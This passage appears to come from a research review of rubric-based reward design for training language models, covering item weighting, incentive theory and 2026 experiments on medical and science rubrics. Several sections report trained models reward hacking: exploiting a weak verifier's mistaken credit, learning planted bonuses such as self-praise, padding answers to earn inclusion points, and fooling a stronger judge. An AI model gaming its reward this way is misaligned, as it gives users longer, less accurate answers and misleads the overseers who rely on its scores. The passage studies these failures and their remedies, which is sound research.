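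A trained model can also do the pooling. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses rubrics for emotional support that change during a conversation, since someone may need comfort at first and practical help later. Each rubric item belongs to one of three fixed groups: understanding the person's situation, acknowledging their feelings, and helping them to act. A language model writes new items at every turn and sets a weight for each group. The items within a group count equally.

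The researchers trained this rubric writer on 2,800 pairs of replies. For each pair, a majority of three people chose the preferred reply. The rubric writer received more reward when its rubric scored the preferred reply higher, and when it gave the most weight to the kind of support that reply offered most. It could then propose weights for a new conversation, which a table of fitted weights cannot do.

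Chat models trained with these rubrics did better than earlier ones on three tests of empathy, but the size of the gain depended heavily on which language model did the grading. On one test, the lead over the best earlier method was 55 points with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge and 13 points with GPT-5.5. The comparison covers the whole method, so the contribution of the learned weights is unknown.

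Yao and colleagues also pooled lessons, but from test results. In a separate experiment, they collected written advice about which evidence had misled the judge on past problems, and kept each piece only if it made the judge's rankings agree better with the tests. A model then used advice from other problems to help write a rubric for a new one. When these rubrics guided the search for a solution, one agent solved 67.6% of the problems and another solved 71.4%. When rubrics written without the advice were used to pick among eight finished attempts, the agents solved 63.4% and 69.4%. More than half of the advice came from the same software project as the new problem, so it is uncertain how well it would carry over to unfamiliar projects.

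### Is a preference ever an outcome?

There is a strong case for treating preference-fitted weights as a model of the judge when the judge can't see the outcomes that matter. A person comparing two answers about a possible stroke, for example, never learns what the reader did next. More comparisons would measure people's preferences more precisely but would add no information about strokes.

For other requests, the user's preference is most of what matters. If someone asks for a wedding toast and prefers the shorter version, there is hardly a separate fact about which is better. The participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* judged answers to their own questions, so their choices were closer to an outcome than a physician's opinion of somebody else's answer would be. But they chose right after reading, before they had used the answer. A better outcome to measure would be whether they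 were still satisfied after following the advice.

A model of a judge can be better than the judge, as in Goldberg's study of psychologists, and a rubric-based model can also avoid learning some of the judge's biases. Gaebler and colleagues deliberately corrupted some preference data so that the labels increasingly favored recommending stereotypically female jobs to women and male jobs to men. Ordinary reward models learned the bias and passed it on to the models they trained. Rubric-based rewards passed on very little of it, because their items could record that an answer treated men and women differently but not which of them it favored, so the weighted sum had no good way to represent the bias. The rubric did pick up a bias toward sycophancy from Gemma's rankings, because sycophancy had its own item.

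Results can also mislead. Yao and colleagues cite research showing that the tests in problem sets like SWE-bench sometimes accept wrong fixes and reject correct ones. Weights fitted to those tests would reproduce some of the errors, just as Sarbin's formula would have reproduced any bias in professors' grading. Still, a test runs the program, so its result doesn't depend on how well organized the code looks.

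None of these studies fitted one set of weights to preferences and another to results for the same answers. Doing so would show how much the difference between preferences and results matters in practice. Programming would be a good area for this comparison, since a developer can ask people which of two programs they prefer and then run both.

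## Do crude weights still work when a model is trained to score well on the rubric?

Crude weights can still work when a model is trained on the rubric, but the conditions that make them safe are harder to meet. The flat maximum concerns rules that rank a fixed set of cases. A prisoner, for example, can't change the elementary school history that counts toward his VRAG score. Training, however, changes a model's answers toward whatever scores highest, so the final answers may be very different from the ones used to check the rubric. In recent experiments with small models, changing the points usually made little difference, while missing items and verifiers that gave credit too easily did much more harm.

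### When the answers can change

In the earlier three-item example, the best weights, v, are 3, 2 and 1, and the rubric's weights, w, are all 1. If each pair of items correlates .5 across a fixed set of answers, the rubric's totals correlate .980 with the totals from the best weights, partly because the items overlap.

Training can remove the protection that the overlap gives. Suppose a system can improve each item separately, by amounts x₁, x₂ and x₃, within the budget

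x₁² + x₂² + x₃² ≤ 1

Because of the squares, each further improvement to an item costs more than the last. The system gets the highest rubric score by improving the items in proportion to the rubric's weights, and it would achieve the most real value by improving them in proportion to the best weights. The value it achieves, as a share of the best possible, is

share = (v₁w₁ + v₂w₂ + v₃w₃) / √((v₁² + v₂² + v₃²) · (w₁² + w₂² + w₃²))

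This is the cosine of the angle between the two sets of weights. In the example it is 6/√(14 × 3) = .926.

| Mistake in the rubric | Correlation with the best totals, fixed answers, items correlated .5 | Share of the best value, items improved separately |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights when the best are 3, 2 and 1 | .980 | .926 |
| Omits one of three equally important items | .943 | .816 |
| Omits the most important item when the best weights are 3, 2 and 1 | .866 | .567 |
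| Adds an item that it should subtract | .577 | .333 |

The last column matches the earlier figures for uncorrelated items. Equal weights lose about 7% instead of 2%, which is still tolerable, while omitting one of three equally important items loses 18% instead of 6%. This is only an illustration, since nobody knows a language model's real budget, but it shows how much of the protection came from the overlap between items.

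Omitting an item from the rubric can also make the score rise while the real value falls. Suppose the system starts by dividing its budget equally among three equally important items. If it is then trained on a rubric that omits the third item, it moves that item's share to the first two. The rubric score rises by 22%, and the real value falls by 18%.

Crude weights would still be protected if the items improved in the same pattern as their old correlations. For example, a model that learned to explain the danger of a stroke might also get better at asking when the symptoms began. But if improving one item tends to worsen another, for instance because complete answers are rarely short, the loss is larger than in the table. With correlations of −.3, a rubric that omits the most important item achieves only 9% of the best value.

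The result is much more fragile if further improvements to an item don't get harder. Suppose the budget is x₁ + x₂ + x₃ ≤ 1, with no negative amounts. Under equal weights, every way of dividing the full budget earns the same score. If one weight rises by 1%, the system scores highest by putting the whole budget into that item, and the real value is 3, 2 or 1 depending on which item it is. In the fixed set of answers, the same 1% change moves the correlation with the best totals by less than .001.

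Rubric items are less extreme than this because most of them are yes-or-no. Once an answer satisfies an item, the model can gain more points only from other items. The order in which it learns them then depends on how many points each one gives for the effort. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* gives the example of a correct decision about how urgently a patient needs care and a reminder to stay hydrated. If the two items carry equal points, the reminder earns them with almost no effort, while the decision takes clinical reasoning that a small model may lack. Rubric writers assign points for importance and usually leave difficulty out.

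### Two older versions of the problem

Economists have studied this problem in pay. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, considered an employee who divides effort among several tasks. If a bonus depends on the tasks that are easy to measure, the employee may neglect the others. For example, a teacher whose pay depends on test scores has a reason to spend less time encouraging curiosity. Their model can explain why an employer might pay a fixed wage even when good measures of output exist and employees respond strongly to bonuses.

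This argument depends on the tasks competing for effort. If working harder on one task also made the others easier, a bonus for the first would improve performance on all of them, as happens with positively related items in the example above.

*Misaligned Agents* (2026), a recent paper on managers' incentives, adds that the best contract gives less weight to whatever is poorly measured. This still distorts the manager's decisions toward the well-measured side, but raising the weight on the poorly measured side would only encourage more gaming. In a rubric, an important item may therefore deserve fewer points than its importance suggests if the verifier can't score it reliably. Fan and colleagues' failed attempt to raise the weights of items that their verifier scored inaccurately is consistent with this, although they were only ranking fixed answers.

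*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) describes choosing a reward for an AI system as closely related to the employer's problem. A developer can't pay a model a fixed wage, but can weaken the incentive by penalizing the model for drifting away from its original behavior. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tried this with a small model and medical rubrics. A strong enough penalty restored the quality that training had destroyed, but only because the model almost stopped learning.

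*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) proves a more general result about omissions. The paper models the world as a set of attributes, with limits on which combinations are feasible. A system maximizes a proxy that rises with some of the attributes and ignores the rest. The first theorem is that if this process settles down, every ignored attribute ends at its lowest possible value, because any resources used for an ignored attribute could raise the proxy instead.

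The paper's second theorem gives two conditions under which maximizing the proxy is sure to push human satisfaction below any chosen level. First, for every level of satisfaction, the feasible states that reach it must lie within limits, so that no attribute can sink forever while others make up for it. Second, the ignored attributes must be able to sink far enough.

Something close to the first theorem's result happens in practice. In one experiment described below, a model trained on science rubrics eventually hit the length limit on every answer.

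### When the verifier gives credit by mistake

A trained model can get an undeserved high score because the verifier marks an item wrongly, or because the rubric leaves something out even though the verifier marks every item correctly. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) designed an experiment to separate these two causes in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. "Reward hacking" means raising a reward without doing what it was supposed to encourage.

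They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on 12,519 medical questions and, separately, on 19,806 science questions. Each question had its own rubric, written by language models. They trained once with a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three stronger models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, then marked the same answers on the same rubric items. The panel's marks matched those of medical and science experts about as well as human experts typically match one another. Because the rubric and the answers are the same, any difference between the verifier's score and the panel's comes from the verifier.

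Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the items the verifier had just begun to credit. They calculated the share of this new credit, weighted by points, that all three panel models rejected.

| Verifier | Field | New credit that was wrong, first check | New credit that was wrong, end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Medicine | 39% | 65% |
| Weak | Science | 63% | 75% |
| Strong | Medicine | 15% to 21% throughout | no upward trend |
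| Strong | Science | 19% to 28% throughout | no upward trend |

Ordinary mistakes explain most of the weak verifier's high first figure for medicine. The untrained model's answers deserved credit on only about a quarter of the items, and the weak verifier wrongly gave credit on about 10% of all items. Mistakes would therefore make up more than a third of the credit even if the model weren't exploiting anything. The same rough calculation for the strong verifier gives 18%, about what it showed throughout training. So training increased the weak verifier's errors but left the strong verifier's share of errors about where it started.

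On HealthBench, which the researchers did not use for training, the score of the model trained with the weak verifier rose from .214 to .293 by step 200 and then slipped to .277, while the weak verifier's own score kept rising. The model trained with the strong verifier reached .316 by the end. When the researchers repeated the weak-verifier run with models two and four times as large, the share of wrong credit rose by about 25 points in both runs.

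Language models also sorted 53,447 wrong credits by cause. In about a third, an item required two things and the verifier accepted an answer that had only one. In a fifth, the answer was on the right topic but didn't make the specific claim the item required. The mix was nearly the same for both verifiers, although the weak one made about seven times as many mistakes. A rubric writer could prevent some of these mistakes by putting only one requirement in each item.

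Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted errors in the verifier's scores by adding a bonus of 0.5 whenever an answer had a certain feature, such as particular words, a set format, a blessing or praise for itself. They tried four such features in each of two sets of tasks. The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight runs, after 68 to 478 steps. It never did in the other two, possibly because its answers rarely had the feature to begin with.

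Training on HealthBench raised the model's score from 42.8 to 47.4, but when the training also included a bonus for self-praise, the score fell to 36.1.

The model was slowest to exploit features that good answers tended to lack. When the odds of a feature appearing in a successful answer were about half the odds of it appearing in an unsuccessful one, exploitation began after more than 450 steps. When the odds were about equal, it began within 116 steps. There were only six such runs, so the pattern is tentative, but it suggests that a feature that looks harmless on a fixed set of answers can be among the first that training exaggerates.

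### Does a better verifier always train a better model?

A verifier that agrees more often with strong judges doesn't always train a better model. Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, selected 12 verifiers for training runs on medical, legal and financial rubrics. They measured how well each verifier agreed with three strong models on a fixed set of answers, then had the strong models score the trained models on other questions. Models trained with some of the cheapest verifiers scored on average 1 to 3 points below the best, and grading with those verifiers cost about 99% less than grading with the strong models.

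Very weak verifiers did harm, particularly when the model being trained was small. But two verifiers with the same agreement score (about .76, where 1 is perfect) had opposite results on the hard HealthBench questions. Gemma 4 26B trained one of the best models, while Qwen3 8B, grading a copy of itself, left the copy worse than before training. Plesner and colleagues did not investigate why. A model that grades its own copies may share their blind spots, which a fixed set of answers might not reveal.

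These results are consistent with those of Mahmoud and colleagues, whose weak verifier also improved the model before the score slipped. They suggest that the kind of verifier error matters as well as the number. Answers can't reliably earn points from random mistakes, but they can from consistent ones, such as always accepting half of a two-part item.

A model can learn to fool a stronger judge too. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in verifiers, describes an experiment in which verifiers that reasoned before marking seemed to solve the problem. But the trained model had learned to write answers that also fooled the stronger judge used to check it, and it won 89.6% of comparisons on a creative writing test.

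### When the marks are right but the rubric is incomplete

Mahmoud and colleagues then asked whether the model trained with the strong verifier really gave better medical answers. They had the panel compare its answers with those of the untrained model, first with the rubric and then without it.

The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they didn't. Leaving out ties, they chose the trained model with the rubric and the untrained model without it in 304 of 432 cases. The same three models judged both ways, so the quality of the judges can't explain the difference.

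The rubric-free judges also rated the answers from 1 to 7 on several qualities.

| Quality | Untrained model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The trained model did better only on completeness, which may be because the rubrics mostly rewarded answers for including things. A language model sorted 12,956 rubric items by what they rewarded. Items that gave points for including something, such as a fact, a list of symptoms or advice to see a doctor, held 90.2% of the weight. Items about what to avoid, such as false statements, held only 8.6%. During training, the share of the first group that the answers satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of the second fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

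As the answers grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters, they made more factual claims, and therefore more false ones. Answers that satisfied more of the rubric items that reward including something had more false claims, but the proportion of false claims was no higher. The model wasn't necessarily getting worse at medicine, but readers faced more mistakes in its answers.

It is hard to write a list that avoids this problem. A physician can name ten facts that a good answer should include, but can't list every way an answer can be misleading, padded or overconfident. It also matters whether the rubric's writer has a reference answer. In *Checking the Checkers*, models trained on rubrics written without one scored 32.0 on HealthBench, compared with 35.9 for models trained on rubrics written with one.

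HealthBench's rubrics, which physicians wrote, are less lopsided, with 76.1% of the weight on what an answer should contain and 22.5% on what it should avoid. When Mahmoud and colleagues compared the two models on HealthBench questions, the verdicts were reversed in 33% of cases, compared with 70% before, and the overall rating fell by 0.24 instead of 1.02. But the researchers had trained the model on the other rubrics, so this doesn't show what training on HealthBench's rubrics would do.

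### How far to trust the reversal

The evidence for the reversal has several weaknesses. The policy (the model in training) had only 7 billion parameters, far fewer than commercial models have, and the researchers used larger versions only to test the verifier's errors. They ran each training setup once, so chance could explain part of any difference. The link between the lopsided items and the worse answers is a correlation, because nobody changed the items and retrained the model.

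All the judges were language models. The rubric-free judges had instructions to score an answer that lists many items and gets several wrong below a shorter, accurate one. That standard is sensible for medical advice, but it makes the judges more likely to rule against long answers.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports a similar comparison in four fields, using a different small model. The table shows how often each of two judges, working without a rubric, preferred the untrained model to one trained on a weighted sum of rubric items.

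| Field | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | 0.0% | 1.4% |

Both judges rated the medical answers worse and the writing better after training, but they disagreed almost completely on science. A verdict given without a rubric therefore cannot replace an outcome criterion, and the size of the effect depends a lot on the judge.

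The medical result is the most believable because other evidence supports it. The same trained model lost more than half its score on the physicians' criteria described earlier. Its reply to "My baby has a fever" was almost 11,000 characters long and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case, including one that the advice to get care shouldn't be buried in a long text.

### Changing the weights

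If the rubrics put too little weight on errors to avoid, one remedy is to increase it. Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Eat Your Precision* by having a language model raise the weights of the items on what to avoid before training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the medical rubrics. They also tried adding two general items to every rubric, one against unnecessary content and one against false claims.

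Their own method, called FORK, scores the answer itself as well as the list. It splits an answer into sentences and calculates the share that are both necessary and factually correct, which the researchers call precision. It calls the usual weighted rubric score recall, and combines the two as

reward = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An answer with a recall of .8 and a precision of .2 scores .32, while one with .5 for both scores .5. A plain average would give both answers .5. With this formula, an answer can't make up for a page of padding by satisfying a few more items.

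GPT-5.4 then compared each trained model's answers with the untrained model's, without a rubric.

| Training reward | Recall | Wins against the untrained model, medical test | Wins, HealthBench | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 35.7 | 3.1% | 7.1% | 9,195 |
| Heavier weights on items about what to avoid | 36.4 | 8.5% | 6.3% | 9,106 |
| Two general items added | 37.6 | 4.3% | 18.5% | 8,457 |
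| Overall preference, no sum | 27.5 | 65.4% | 71.6% | 3,584 |
| FORK | 32.5 | 68.0% | 74.1% | 3,533 |

The untrained model had a recall of 22.6 and wrote 2,432 characters on average. With heavier weights, the trained model's answers were barely shorter, and it still lost more than 90% of the comparisons. Reweighting can only strengthen items already in the rubric, and a typical rubric had few items about what to avoid. About 26 other items diluted the effect of even the two general ones.

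GPT-5.4 was instructed to penalize the same things that FORK penalizes, because Ryu and colleagues used the same judging prompt as Mahmoud and colleagues. With a different prompt, FORK's answers won 84.8% and 88.6% of the comparisons, so the result doesn't depend on that wording, though it still depends on a language model's judgment of what is necessary and true. The method in the fourth row, in which a model judged only which answer was better overall, did almost as well but covered less of the rubric. These results give little support to the older literature's preference for fixed rules over holistic judgment.

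*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested POW3R, a method that gives more weight during training to the items that best distinguish between answers. On difficult HealthBench questions, a strong judge gave the resulting model 27.0%, compared with 28.2% for ordinary training. The items that best separate answers may be the ones the model is learning to exploit, in which case the extra weight makes the problem worse.

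### Changing how the items combine

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found that tripling the weight of critical medical items did no good, while giving credit for a group only when an answer satisfied all its items recovered part of the loss. The paper's formula for the incentive explains why. In a plain sum, a better chance of satisfying an item is worth that item's points, whatever happens elsewhere. In a group, it is worth

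points for the whole group × chance that the answer satisfies all the other items

Suppose a group has three one-point items, and the model satisfies two of them 90% of the time and the third only 20% of the time. The formula assumes that success on each item is independent of the others. Raising the model's chance on the hard item by 10 percentage points gains .1 × 3 × .81 = .24 points, while the same improvement on an easy item gains only .1 × 3 × .18 = .05. A plain sum would add .1 points in either case, so the easy item would be the better one to work on.

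Training on the weighted sum lowered the score on the physicians' criteria from 54.1 to 26.0. Rewritten groups with a failure condition raised it only to 36.8, recovering less than half of the loss, apparently because the groups' scores are still added together, so extra material can still earn points in another group. The untrained model isn't an ideal target either, since its cautious answers satisfied only about a quarter of HealthBench's more detailed items.

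The paper also ruled out some simpler explanations. Limiting the length of the answers made them 42% shorter but left the score at 27.1. Training the model to imitate good answers from the same collection, without any rubric reward, raised it to 66.3. In a separate set of runs, the score fell quickly, from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 of 300 steps.

After training on the weighted sum of rubric items, scores for appropriateness fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing. In medicine, a model could earn points just by naming a test or a disease, while science items often required a derivation. The paper does not explain the gain in writing.

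### Scoring a random subset

Yang and colleagues' remedy, Rubric Dropout, leaves out a random share of the rubric items at every training step. All 16 answers to a question are scored on the same reduced list, which keeps their scores comparable. The list changes at the next step, so no shortcut earns points every time.

Researchers trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the verifier. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the models' answers to questions from other data sets. In ordinary training of the 8-billion-parameter model on medical rubrics, the score from Claude peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while the score from GPT-4o-mini climbed to 72%. On science, the score from Claude fell 21.5 points from its peak.

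| Items left out | Medicine, peak | Medicine, average over steps 400 to 600 | Science, peak | Science, average over steps 400 to 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Leaving out half the rubric items raised scores late in training by 2 points in medicine and 7 in science. The peaks hardly changed, so the method mainly slows the decline. The science score still fell 16.4 points after its peak. There was only one run per setting, though the method also helped the two smaller models in most settings.

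Rubric Dropout doesn't correct the weights. Over many steps, randomly omitting items shrinks every item's influence by the same proportion, and training rescales the scores anyway, so the average incentive stays the same. The method helps by making the incentive noisier for an answer whose advantage comes from a single item. This benefit is smaller if another item rewards the same thing. When half the list is omitted at random, two near-copies of an item are both absent only about a quarter of the time. The researchers got better results by omitting similar items together.

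Since the peaks are about equal, a developer who knew when to stop could do nearly as well without it. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a stopping signal that needs no stronger judge. They have the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measure how likely it would be to write them without the rubric. In all four main runs, this likelihood stopped improving within 100 steps of the panel's peak, while the verifier's score kept rising almost to the end. But the signal measures only how well the model has absorbed the rubric. In the medical run with the strong verifier, the signal kept improving until near the end, although the rubric-free judges disliked the result.

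### Repairing the items before training

Another approach is to look for missing rubric items before the model can exploit their absence. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, have one language model write an answer that gets full marks despite a serious defect. A second confirms the defect, and a third revises the rubric to catch it, for up to seven rounds. In one example, an answer correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia, an error that a rubric checking only the capital would miss.

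All the items have equal weights, so any gain comes from the items themselves. On nine sets of answer pairs with the better answer marked, the repaired rubrics picked it 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for rubrics that a language model wrote in one step. Models trained on the repaired rubrics did best in 13 of 15 comparisons. The attacks find only defects that a language model can both invent and recognize.

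### Which errors training magnifies

The three-item example suggests that training could greatly magnify errors in the weights if improvements were easy and unlimited, but the experiments mostly don't show this. Tripling the points on critical items, raising the weight of items about what to avoid and favoring the most informative items all left the trained models about as bad as before, or slightly worse. Loye and colleagues also got similar results from fixed weights and weights chosen for each task, though they weighted only four broad dimensions. The exception is the pairwise weights of Yang, Pan and colleagues, which improved small models more than equal weights did, but the model that set the weights also graded the test. Better weights may help when the rubric's items are good, but they don't seem to make up for bad items.

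Misjudged items are more dangerous, but the harm depends on the verifier. In medicine, the share of credit that the weak verifier gave wrongly rose from 39% to 65%, while the strong verifier's share stayed near its starting level. A developer can find these errors fairly easily by having a stronger judge or a physician mark a sample of recent answers on the same items.

Missing items are the hardest problem because marking every item correctly doesn't reveal them. On a fixed set of answers, a rubric with no item on padding may still rank the answers well, if the thorough ones are no more padded than the rest. Training on that rubric can then make every answer three times as long without lowering its score. A rubric writer can't anticipate everything that might go wrong, which may be why FORK, with a check on every sentence, did so much better than adding weight or adding two more items to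 the list.
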